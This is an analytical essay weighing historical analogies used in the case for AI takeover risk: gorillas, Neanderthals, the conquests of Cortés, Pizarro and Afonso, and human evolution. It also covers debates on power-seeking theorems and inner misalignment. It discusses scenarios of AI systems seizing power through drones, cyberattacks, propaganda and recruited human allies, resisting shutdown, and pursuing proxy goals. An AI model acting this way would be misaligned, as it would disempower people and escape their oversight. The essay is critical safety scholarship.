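Differences in intelligence among people don't show a strong effect on power either. According to Grace, people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa isn't a major force in the world. She also points out that money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty help people gain power, and that AI systems may start with little of these. The case for AI catastrophe assumes that an advantage in intelligence eventually outweighs such disadvantages, and she knows of no reason to think so.

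One objection is that people differ little in intelligence compared with their distance from a chimpanzee or a superintelligent machine, so we shouldn't expect large differences in power among them. Grace and the philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), both reply with chess ratings. The Elo system predicts the result of a game from the difference between the players' ratings. Vinding puts an early beginner at about 300, the highest human rating at 2882, and the best possible machine at about 3600. On these figures, the human range is more than three times as wide as the gap between the best human and perfect play.

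People seem to differ more than the objection assumes, at least in chess. But Vinding himself notes that a player 700 rating points behind wins only around 1.5% of the time, so a gap much smaller than the human range is enough to lose almost every game. If competition for power resembles chess in this respect, the best humans could be close to the limit of what is possible and still lose.

### Brains and culture

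The main rival explanation of human dominance is culture, meaning the knowledge, tools and habits that people learn from one another and pass on. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do more because his society has stored up thousands of years of discoveries and can coordinate millions of strangers.

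The best-known defence of this view is *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes European explorers dying in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. They tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate, but they didn't prepare it safely, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. A commenter summarising Henrich under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds that chimpanzees beat people on some tests of working memory and at some games of strategy. Humans stand out for learning by demonstration and for forming large groups. Groups that became small and isolated sometimes lost technology their ancestors had, such as boats.

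The timing also favours culture as the source of human power. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old, but farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. The writer David Chapman, quoted by another commenter, says that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. This seems exaggerated, since hunter-gatherers had fire and spread from Africa to Australia and the Americas, while chimpanzees stayed in African forests and woodlands. Still, nobody thinks better brains explain the growth in human power since the invention of writing.

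Vinding goes further and argues that the human advantage over chimpanzees cannot recur. Humans went from having no symbolic language or cumulative technology to having both, which he calls zero-to-one differences. A machine could slightly improve our predictions of planetary motion, but it couldn't repeat the step from no physics to physics. He concludes that people who rely on the chimpanzee analogy overestimate the chance that a single AI system will suddenly leave everyone else behind.

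His argument is a good reason to doubt that AI systems would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees, but a weaker one to doubt that they could overpower us. Understanding how a weapon works doesn't protect anyone from it, and one human society can conquer another even when both have language and cumulative technology.

Defenders of the species analogy also reply that culture needs intelligence. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a baby chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her alongside their infant son for nine months. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never said a word. Her vocal tract was partly responsible, but apes that were later taught to sign also fell far short of an ordinary child. A chimpanzee surrounded by human culture doesn't become powerful, and neither does a human without culture. Since intelligence and culture are both necessary,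 it makes little sense to ask which contributed more, and it is unclear what AI Impacts' summary could mean by saying that human dominance is "primarily" due to cognition.

The history, then, supports the claim that creatures that can absorb and extend a large culture, and have one available, can gain power over creatures that can't do this. Whether AI systems would have both the ability and the culture is a separate question. Grace guesses that they would be better than humans at extracting what humanity knows and at coordinating with one another, which would put them in an even stronger position than a comparison of individual intelligence suggests. A commenter on the forum post notes that training a human expert from scratch takes 20 to 30 years, while an AI system might copy itself in seconds or minutes. Carlsmith points out that human corporations can do much more than individuals, but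 that human abilities still limit them and human values still guide them. Neither would be true of a corporation made up entirely of AI systems.

This reply is also open to doubt. Some knowledge exists only in factories and habits, and AI systems may not be able to read it. Grace also observes that a person's power depends heavily on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them and let them vote, and people may not extend these privileges to machines. If owners keep what their AI systems earn, the systems may accumulate very little.

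The reply about sharing and copying is strong because of facts about software, which people did not learn by studying other species. The reply may well rescue the conclusion that AI systems could overpower people, but the species analogy then adds only the general lesson that minds and culture together can give power, which most listeners already believed.

### Neanderthals

Gorillas have almost no cumulative culture, so comparing them with humans can't separate the effects of intelligence from those of culture. Neanderthals look like a better test. They lived in Europe and western Asia for about 300,000 years, made tools, used fire and hunted large animals. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans arrived. If they disappeared because they were less intelligent, that would support the premise that intelligence gives power in a case where both species had culture.

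Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration and random species drift*, modelled how modern humans replaced Neanderthals without giving either species an advantage. In their model, small bands of Neanderthals and modern humans die out at random, and other bands, also chosen at random, expand to replace them. More modern humans occasionally arrive from Africa. Under these rules, modern humans eventually replace the Neanderthals.

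Some invented numbers make it clear why. Suppose one modern band enters a territory with room for 100 bands. Since every band has the same prospects, there is a 1 in 100 chance that its descendants will eventually fill the whole territory. Usually they die out instead. But more bands keep coming from Africa, and after 300 separate attempts the chance that at least one has succeeded is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

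In Kolodny and Feldman's model, modern humans can try again after each failure because a population elsewhere replaces them. Neanderthals have no such population, so they cannot recover from even one failure. Kolodny and Feldman found that a wide range of parameter values gave results consistent with the evidence. They offer the model as a null hypothesis, the default explanation that a theory of modern human superiority would have to beat.

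Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 individuals over 10,000 years, without competition from modern humans. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest population. They then added Allee effects, the difficulties small populations have in reproducing, for example because mates are hard to find. If a quarter or fewer of the females gave birth in a given year, populations of up to 1,000 could disappear. When they combined inbreeding and Allee effects with random fluctuations in births, deaths and the sex ratio, populations of every size they tried could die out.

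Both models make the Neanderthals' disappearance less informative about whether modern humans were more intelligent, though neither is evidence that the two were equally intelligent. Suppose Neanderthals had a 95% chance of disappearing if modern humans were more intelligent, and an 80% chance if they weren't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, which would raise someone's confidence that modern humans were more intelligent from 50% to only 54%. These percentages are again invented, but any model in which Neanderthals usually die out even if modern humans weren't more intelligent pushes the ratio toward 1.

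A cognitive difference could still have mattered by affecting the population sizes and migration that the modellers used as inputs. Neanderthal populations may have been small because their technology supported fewer people, and modern humans may have kept arriving because they were better at surviving in new places.

The direct case for such a difference comes from archaeology. In *How to Think Like a Neandertal* (2012), Thomas Wynn and Frederick Coolidge credit Neanderthals with great practical skill but suggest that they had a somewhat smaller working memory, which made them less inventive. Neanderthal tools changed very slowly. Modern humans in Europe were carving ivory figures by about 40,000 years ago, including one with a lion's head and a human body. Archaeologists have found nothing comparable from Neanderthals.

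In *Neandertal Demise* (2014), Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks reviewed the archaeological comparisons that researchers had used to explain the Neanderthals' extinction, including those about weapons and ways of getting food. They concluded that the Neanderthal and modern human records aren't different enough to show that Neanderthals died out because they were inferior, and they suggested interbreeding and assimilation as a better explanation. Even a clear difference in artefacts would be hard to interpret, because a larger population with more contact between groups could produce better tools without having better brains. The Neanderthal case therefore has the same problem as the gorilla case, and at present it adds little support for the premise that intelligence gives power.

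### What "intelligence" means in the analogy

Müller and Cannon argue that the theoretical case uses the word "intelligence" in two senses, and they accept the orthogonality thesis only for a thin kind of intelligence. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out the case as they present it. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. Its conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

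According to Müller and Cannon, the premise about control concerns general intelligence, which covers the full range of human cognitive abilities, including ethical reasoning. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, skill at achieving whatever goals one has. The conclusion follows only if both premises concern the same kind of intelligence. They suggest that a machine with general intelligence could work out that it shouldn't turn everyone into paperclips.

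Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He imagines a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually mean fewer, so it keeps its goal. The machine might fully understand that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments without caring about it.

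He does describe an exception. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises $10^{17}$ paperclips if it agrees. The first machine changes its goal because that is how to get the most paperclips, so all of its reasoning still serves the goal it started with.

Häggström accepts that his reply fails if three contested philosophical claims are all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that an agent that knows them must act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. He also admits that his reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what is in dispute. His reply still seems sufficient for the limited question of ability, because a machine can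 be dangerous without being wise. Müller and Cannon would need the three claims, or something close to them, to show that a machine with that ability would also be wise.

The species analogy doesn't fit neatly into either sense. Humans have general intelligence, including the ability to reflect on their goals, and they still took over the gorillas' forests. This is some evidence against the idea that a richer intelligence makes its owner safe to live with, although moral reflection later led some people to protect the remaining gorillas. But because humans have more than instrumental intelligence, we can't tell from their success how an agent with only instrumental intelligence would have done. Vinding lists strong cooperation within groups among the main mental differences between humans and chimpanzees, and human cooperation relies partly on promises and a sense of fairness. A machine without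 these might cooperate with copies that share its goals, but the species analogy provides no evidence that this would work.

Another ambiguity affects the redundancy check more. "Intelligence" can mean cognitive abilities such as planning and learning, or it can mean success at achieving goals in many different environments. In an earlier essay, *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding complains that people conflate the two. He says that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy. Their cognitive abilities would have risen enormously, but at first they would be little better at achieving many of their goals.

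A reader of Ngo's report similarly worried that defining intelligence by success makes it true by definition that more intelligence is better for an agent. Ngo agreed that it would be better to define intelligence by cognitive processes. In his conclusion, he describes the AI systems he has in mind as much better than humans at using generalisable cognitive skills to understand the world. Carlsmith also says explicitly that he means abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, not a general power to achieve objectives.

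If intelligence means success at achieving goals, the premise that intelligence gives power is nearly true by definition, and the gorilla example is redundant. It is then harder to show that AI systems will be more intelligent than humanity, because they would need access to energy, tools and allies as well as good reasoning. If intelligence means planning and learning, the premise could be false, so history can support it, but then the objections from culture and from other animals apply. The analogy sounds most convincing when a speaker uses the second meaning to argue that AI systems will be more intelligent than us and the first to argue that they will therefore win.

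### Ability and motive

The species analogy does support the premise that intelligence gives power for someone like Nadia, who had never considered the question. But it is a single case, in which culture was as necessary as brains. To reach a conclusion about AI, she must also assume that the advantage would hold against creatures that already have language, science and weapons. The comparison with gorillas provides no evidence about that. Someone who accepts the assumption for other reasons, such as Grace's guess that AI systems would coordinate better than people, can apply it to AI directly.

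The analogy also leaves out what AI systems would want. People cleared forests where gorillas lived because they wanted timber and farmland, wants that came from human evolution and human societies. Anyone who pictures AI systems doing the same to us implicitly assumes that their wants will conflict with ours. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, makes this assumption explicit in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, where he predicts conflict if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be. His prediction is reasonable if AI systems want dominance, but human dominance over gorillas is no reason to think that they will. Ngo treats the claims that AI systems will pursue large-scale goals and that those goals will conflict with ours as separate premises, and the gorilla analogy alone gives no reason to believe either.

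## The conquistadors, and the premise that AI systems would seek power

The defeat of the Aztecs is a closer match for an AI takeover than the fate of the gorillas, because the Aztecs had cities, laws, armies and diplomats. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, written for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues that three small groups of Europeans each overpowered much larger societies in the early sixteenth century. He thinks an AI system with only a modest advantage might do the same.

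### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He entered its capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. His expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated this force and recruited the survivors. Meanwhile the people of Tenochtitlan had begun to rebel, and in the summer of 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out of the city at night with heavy losses. They came back the next year with a huge army of local allies and captured the city.

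Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he entered the Inca empire in 1532. He told the emperor, Atahualpa, that he came in peace, then ambushed him at their meeting. He held Atahualpa hostage and gave orders to the Incas through him. After killing Atahualpa, he ruled through puppet emperors. Manco Inca, the most important of them, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake Cuzco. The Spaniards put down the last resistance in 1572.

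Much of the world's trade crossed the Indian Ocean, and in 1506 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque helped his king plan to seize the harbours that controlled it. He fought states that were far richer than Portugal and sometimes had more cannon than he did. He took Goa and Malacca, and later Hormuz, but his attack on Aden failed in 1513 and left the Red Sea route open. So Kokotajlo is too generous in saying that Afonso completed the plan by that year.

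On Kokotajlo's account, the cases compare as follows:

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | about 500 at first, about 1,000 at the final siege | 168 at first | usually about 1,000 |
| Opponent | Aztec empire | Inca empire | several Indian Ocean states |
| Epidemic | smallpox, from 1520 | yes, before he arrived | none |
| Local divisions | many peoples resented Aztec rule | civil war | local conflicts, but no civil war |
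| What he took | the empire | the empire | strategic ports |

Technology is part of Kokotajlo's explanation. The Spaniards had steel armour, horses and guns, and the Portuguese had better ships. But he doesn't think these advantages were enough, since Aztec warriors could still kill men in armour and gunpowder was scarce. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and going home. Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country much better than Cortés did.

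So Kokotajlo adds strategic and diplomatic skill, which he thinks came from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts along the African coast. He calls this a "non-expert guess". The 500 local warriors might also have failed for other reasons. They could not have claimed to represent a powerful foreign king, a claim that he thinks may have helped Cortés and Pizarro get an audience. They would also have belonged to a city with old enemies, who might have trusted strangers more.

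He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even with a tiny share of the resources, only a modest advantage in technology and cunning, little knowledge of its opponents, and leaders who are fighting one another. Better software for drones, cyberattacks and propaganda might therefore be enough for an AI system to do the same, without swarms of tiny self-copying robots. He also suggests that humans could be fighting other humans who have AI advisers, and that the advisers could gradually become the real rulers.

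Kokotajlo says that he isn't a historian, that he hasn't studied the cases in detail, and that they don't prove anything about AI. He denies that he picked them because they fit, and says he predicted a third case from the first two before he had heard of Afonso. But Pánfilo de Narváez, who had tried to arrest Cortés in Mexico, failed when he later marched about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived.

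### From an advantage to intelligence

The conquest analogy differs from the species analogy, in which one side is much more intelligent than the other. Both sides in the conquests were human, and there is no reason to think that Spaniards were more intelligent than Aztecs or Incas. The conquests therefore show at most that a modest advantage in technology, organization or information can give power, not that intelligence does.

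To reach a conclusion about AI, we need a further premise, which is that greater intelligence would give an AI system an advantage of this kind and at least this size. Kokotajlo comes close to stating it. He admits that no AI system would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that superior intelligence might have the same benefits. If we write $A$ for "greater intelligence gives AI systems an advantage like the conquistadors'" and $W$ for "AI systems can gain power over humans by using it", then the chance that they could gain power in this way is

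$$P(A \wedge W) = P(A) \times P(W \mid A)$$

Suppose a reader assigns 60% to $A$ and 50% to $W$ given $A$, so her probability for both is 30%. If the example of the conquistadors leads her to raise the 50% to 70%, her probability for both rises to 42%. But the example gives her no reason to change the 60%.

The analogy does pass the check for redundancy on the question of how large an advantage conquest requires. Someone can believe that a large enough advantage leads to conquest without knowing how large it must be, just as Bob knows that similar cars have similar prices without knowing the price. The history suggests that steel, horses, ships and some practice may be enough. We would have drawn a different lesson about AI if Cortés had needed 50,000 Spaniards.

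An advantage in experience may not be a good guide to an advantage in intelligence, though. Pizarro knew something Atahualpa didn't, that Cortés had taken an emperor hostage. An AI system would face opponents who have read about both conquistadors and have discussed AI takeover for decades. But AI systems learn from so much human writing that they would start out knowing far more about us than Cortés knew about Mexico.

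Kokotajlo also claims that if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, because they won with fewer advantages. This is true only if their remaining advantages explain why they won. If they won mainly because of disease and local politics, the conquests are a poor guide to how large an advantage an AI system would need.

### Who defeated the Aztecs?

The historian Matthew Restall corrects the story of Cortés and his 500 men in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. The story leaves out tens of thousands of Mesoamericans who served as guides, translators and warriors (Oxford University Press blog, 2021).

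Kokotajlo's own figures for the final siege, from his summary of Wikipedia articles, support Restall. Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. Spaniards made up roughly 0.5% to 1.2% of the attacking army. Alone, they would have been outnumbered by at least 80 to 1. The ranges are too wide to establish which army was bigger. With their allies, the Spaniards could have been outnumbered by almost 4 to 1 or have outnumbered the defenders by 2.5 to 1.

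One could equally describe the siege as a revolt by Tlaxcala and other city-states against a hated empire, helped by a thousand foreign specialists. The specialists mattered a great deal because their boats controlled the lake and cut the island city off from food. But the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to fight. The Aztecs had fought them for decades without conquering them, which is one reason it makes little sense to call the Tlaxcalans traitors.

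Kokotajlo says that the conquests succeeded largely because of diplomacy, and he expects that AI systems could recruit human allies too. He is puzzled that the Spaniards ended up in charge, because they were divided among themselves and an ambitious local ruler might have used one Spanish faction against another. He attributes the outcome partly to Spanish cunning "but mostly other things", which he doesn't specify. This leaves a serious gap in the argument, because the Spaniards' rule over their allies is the part that resembles an AI takeover, and small groups often join winning coalitions but rarely rule them afterwards.

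Part of the answer may be that Spaniards kept arriving while epidemics killed most of Mexico's native population over the following century. Spanish control also spread more slowly than in the usual story. Tlaxcala kept its own government and special privileges under the Spanish crown, and the last independent Maya kingdom fell only in 1697. For a comparison with AI, however, the important date is when people lost their last realistic chance to drive the invaders out, and in central Mexico that may have been quite early.

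Readers of Kokotajlo's post pressed him most on disease. One claimed that it had weakened the Aztecs before Cortés reached Mexico. Kokotajlo looked into this and concluded that smallpox came with the soldiers sent to arrest Cortés, who was already holding the emperor captive. He adds that smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that a huge army still defended Tenochtitlan in 1521.

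These are good replies to the claim that Cortés walked into an empty city, but an epidemic that strikes all the local peoples can still favour the foreigners. Many Spaniards were immune to smallpox because they had survived it in childhood, and ships from Cuba could bring replacements for those who died in battle. The case that disease mattered is stronger for Peru, where an epidemic probably killed Atahualpa's father, the previous emperor, and so helped to start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo accepts that disease may have helped the conquistadors by causing chaos. He falls back on the conclusion that a moderate advantage in technology and experience, combined with general disruption, can let a tiny group dominate a much larger region.

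His best reply is to point to Afonso, who had no comparable epidemic to help him. But Afonso took ports rather than empires, and he had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro. So the only case without such an epidemic is also the only one in which nobody conquered an empire. None of the three shows a small force taking over a large, healthy and united society.

The bridging premise should therefore be that a modest advantage can be enough against a society that is already divided or in crisis. Today's world is divided into rival states, so AI systems might well find humans willing to work with them, but we already know that from the news, without the example of Cortés. A reader who raised her estimate from 50% to 70% on hearing about 500 Spaniards should probably lower it again on hearing that they had at least 80,000 allies. If she settles on 55%, the product is 33%, only three percentage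 points above the product she started with.

### What the conquistadors wanted

Cortés and Pizarro crossed the Atlantic to get gold, land and noble rank. The Spanish crown named Pizarro governor of Peru in 1529, three years before he captured the Inca emperor. We don't need a theory to explain why men like these sought power. Most Spaniards had the same technology but stayed at home.

An AI system wouldn't have the conquistadors' upbringing or debts. Anyone who uses the conquests to predict AI takeover has to add the power-seeking premise, that AI systems would want power too. The fact that the conquistadors sought power can't by itself support this premise, because the question is whether AI systems would resemble them.

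The usual argument for the premise is that power is useful for very different goals (the instrumental convergence thesis). J. Dmitri Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* describes how Bostrom combines this thesis with the orthogonality thesis to argue that a superintelligent system is unlikely to want what we want and will probably be dangerous whatever it wants.

### How much power would an AI system seek?

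Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the thesis comes in several strengths and that its defenders haven't established the one they need. He names the two claims in Bostrom's statement, the weak and strong forms of the thesis, and adds a third:

- Goal Realization (the weak form): several things would be useful for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit (the strong form): a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such things.
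- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue some of these things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that even Goal Pursuit is too weak to support the case for catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people pursue some money, few rob banks, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. The case for catastrophe requires AI systems to be like the people who try to rule the world.

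The common informal defence of this premise starts from misalignment, meaning that an AI system has goals its designers would not want. Thorstad replies that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned in this sense but safe. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this concern. Defenders point to systems that learned the wrong goal. Engineers rewarded one system for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. Thorstad thinks these systems were too simple to be a good guide to a superintelligent one.

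Thorstad's main counterexample is GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everybody tumours so that it can test drugs on them. When Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, it refused for sensible moral reasons. He concludes that capable systems needn't interpret a badly worded instruction so crudely.

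This is the least convincing part of his paper. A good answer to a moral question is evidence that a model understands morality, but Häggström's paperclip machine would understand it too. The conquistadors do provide some evidence here, because they are a counterexample to the idea that understanding morality is enough to stop an agent from seizing power. In 1511 the friar Antonio de Montesinos publicly condemned the colonists on Hispaniola for their cruelty to native people. Cortés and his men were Christians who knew that theft and murder were sins, and they went ahead anyway. Their behaviour still isn't evidence that an AI system would want to seize power. Thorstad could also answer that GPT-4o recognised that saving lives mattered and gave weight to it. People have to test models to find out whether such a model would do the same when acting on its own.

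### Counting goals

Others have tried to prove that AI systems would seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified example, an agent can shut down, which leads to one permanent state, or stay on and choose among three other states. We don't know its goals, so we take four different values and consider all 24 ways of assigning them to the four states. Shutting down gets the highest value in 6 of them, so staying on is better in the other 18.

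The theorem generalizes this. Suppose one action leads to a set of options that includes a relabelled copy of everything another action leads to, and the agent can't reach either set in any other way. Then, whatever values we start with, at least as many ways of reassigning them favour the action with more options as favour the other. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the best strategies for most goals involve accumulating resources at the expense of other agents.

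Thorstad objects that the theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown. If an AI system were already trying to disempower humanity, the theorem would help explain why we couldn't simply switch it off, but it doesn't show that a system would try to disempower us. Thorstad also objects that "power" in the theorem means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, which even a system whose only goal was to save whales would seek.

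He also thinks engineers could easily remove the supposed threat. They could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and the agent has three others to choose from, the state with the highest value is in Dreamland in 100 out of 103 cases, or 97%. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would go there and stay. If we find that absurd because a sensible agent would treat the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is not a good way to predict behaviour.

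Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reassigned versions of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped those two values, he would prefer to rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would greatly increase the number of assignments that favour crime. But the extra assignments wouldn't make it any more likely that he could have grown up to be a criminal. His values had causes, and so would those of an AI system that learned from reasonably good training. This seems right as a criticism of the theorem.

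### Tarsney's partial defence

Thorstad (2024) had already criticised these theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) replies to Thorstad and Gallow, and tries to defend what he thinks is true in the claim that agents tend to seek power. He imagines an agent that always chooses what gives it the best result on average, and whose goals we know nothing about. He models our ignorance by choosing its goals at random, favouring no outcome and requiring only that the agent care about something.

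He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. He distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. In the weak form, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one. In the strict form, it is more likely to choose the more powerful one, and in the absolute form, it is practically certain to.

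Tarsney proves that power is strictly convergent when it means being in a position that offers everything another does and something more. If the better position extends the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing hardware might, power is absolutely convergent, and the agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival and information fit this pattern fairly well, because an agent that survives can usually still do nothing, and an agent that gets free information can always ignore it.

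Most real choices aren't like this, since they open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney shows that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any outcome and has an equal chance of each of the others. In the other, it can raise the probability of any outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the rest. The average result depends on what the agent wants:

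| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes one outcome (values 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 4/5 |
| Agent that likes one outcome (values 1, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from its worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of its favourite. We can't say which position most agents would choose unless we know which kind is more common.

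Tarsney argues that this problem matters much less if AI systems have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position could be better for it, whatever it wants. He thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence in a world like the present one, where nobody can get anything close to absolute power and seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices.

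The conquest analogy can therefore support the power-seeking premise indirectly, because AI systems have more reason to seek power if a modest advantage is enough to get it. But any doubts about the siege of Tenochtitlan weaken this argument too.

Tarsney's results don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He points out that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would happily accept whatever toppings anyone suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. He says he hasn't argued that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he finds it unclear whether aligning them will be hard. To the objection that training might give a system an aversion to power, Tarsney answers that an attraction to power is just as likely if we know nothing about the system's preferences.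 Thorstad thinks we do know something about them, because people will choose the training.

Tarsney adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent system seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. This points to a weakness in Thorstad's standard. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents, but Carlsmith's premise, which Thorstad quotes, requires only that some misaligned systems seek power in harmful ways. If companies trained 100 systems independently and each had a 2% chance of wanting power that badly, the chance that at least one did would be

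$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

The 2% figure is invented, and systems that companies train in similar ways are hardly independent. The one dangerous system would also have to overcome the other 99, as Cortés overcame the troops who came to arrest him. But a defender of the case for catastrophe doesn't have to show that most possible agents would try to rule the world.

Thorstad and Tarsney disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Tarsney's results concern agents whose goals we know nothing about. Thorstad's most persuasive objection is that we will know something about the goals of systems that people have trained. How much we will know depends on how reliably training produces the goals that designers intend, and neither the theorems nor the history of the conquistadors is evidence about that.

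## Human evolution, and the premise that training produces proxy goals

People often use human evolution as evidence on whether training produces the goals that designers intend. The analogy contrasts what natural selection favoured with what people want. Natural selection favours, roughly, inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how successfully an organism passes on its genes, including the copies that its relatives pass on. A woman with no children can add to her inclusive fitness by helping her sister raise more children, because each niece or nephew shares about a quarter of her genes.

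### From natural selection to AI training

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out the analogy in some detail. They describe training as a search. An algorithm adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, until the network scores well on an objective that engineers chose. This search may find a network that itself searches through possible plans and picks the ones that do best by some objective of its own. They summarise the relation between the two searches as

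$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\bigr], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\pi_\theta$ is the behaviour of a network with those weights, $O_{\text{base}}$ is the engineers' objective and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ is the network's own. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and $\arg\max$ means "whatever makes this as large as possible". The network's behaviour is whatever is best by its own objective, and training selects the weights whose behaviour is best by the engineers' objective. Training therefore responds to the network's objective only through its behaviour, so two networks with different objectives get the same score if they behave alike in training.

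Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the objective a system is trained on and the objective it learns. Suppose engineers reward a robot for cleaning floors, and it learns the goal of getting as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans very well in training, but in a house with potted plants it may vacuum up the soil.

In the analogy, natural selection corresponds to training, fitness to the engineers' objective, and the human brain to a network with objectives of its own. The argument then has four steps:

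1. Natural selection favoured organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness.
2. It produced humans, who mostly care about things that used to go with fitness, such as food, sex and friendship.
3. Training an AI system is similar to natural selection in the ways that matter.
4. Trained AI systems will therefore probably care about things that went with high scores in training, rather than what their designers intended.

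Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, uses the same history to make a claim about timing. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry, and they couldn't reason about genetic fitness. Their human descendants can, but they didn't start eating for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. Soares expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will similarly begin to work far outside the situations it met in training, in fields like physics and bioengineering, while the good behaviour it learned in training breaks down. He calls this the sharp left turn.

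Soares also gives a reason that doesn't depend on apes. Accurate thinking is useful almost everywhere, so many kinds of training push a system toward the same skills, but nothing comparable pushes its goals toward ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that training corrects a system's false beliefs because they make its predictions fail, but doesn't correct a goal that merely happens to score well in training and causes problems only later.

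Yudkowsky and Soares brought the analogy to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of their examples is sucralose, a sweetener with practically no calories. Selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which gave people a taste for sweetness. People then invented a way to get the sweetness without the energy. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* calls the comparison a cautionary tale. But Soares also uses it as a reason not to take hope from the apparent helpfulness of ChatGPT and Claude. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him why that helpfulness shouldn't give us hope, he began his answer with the analogy.

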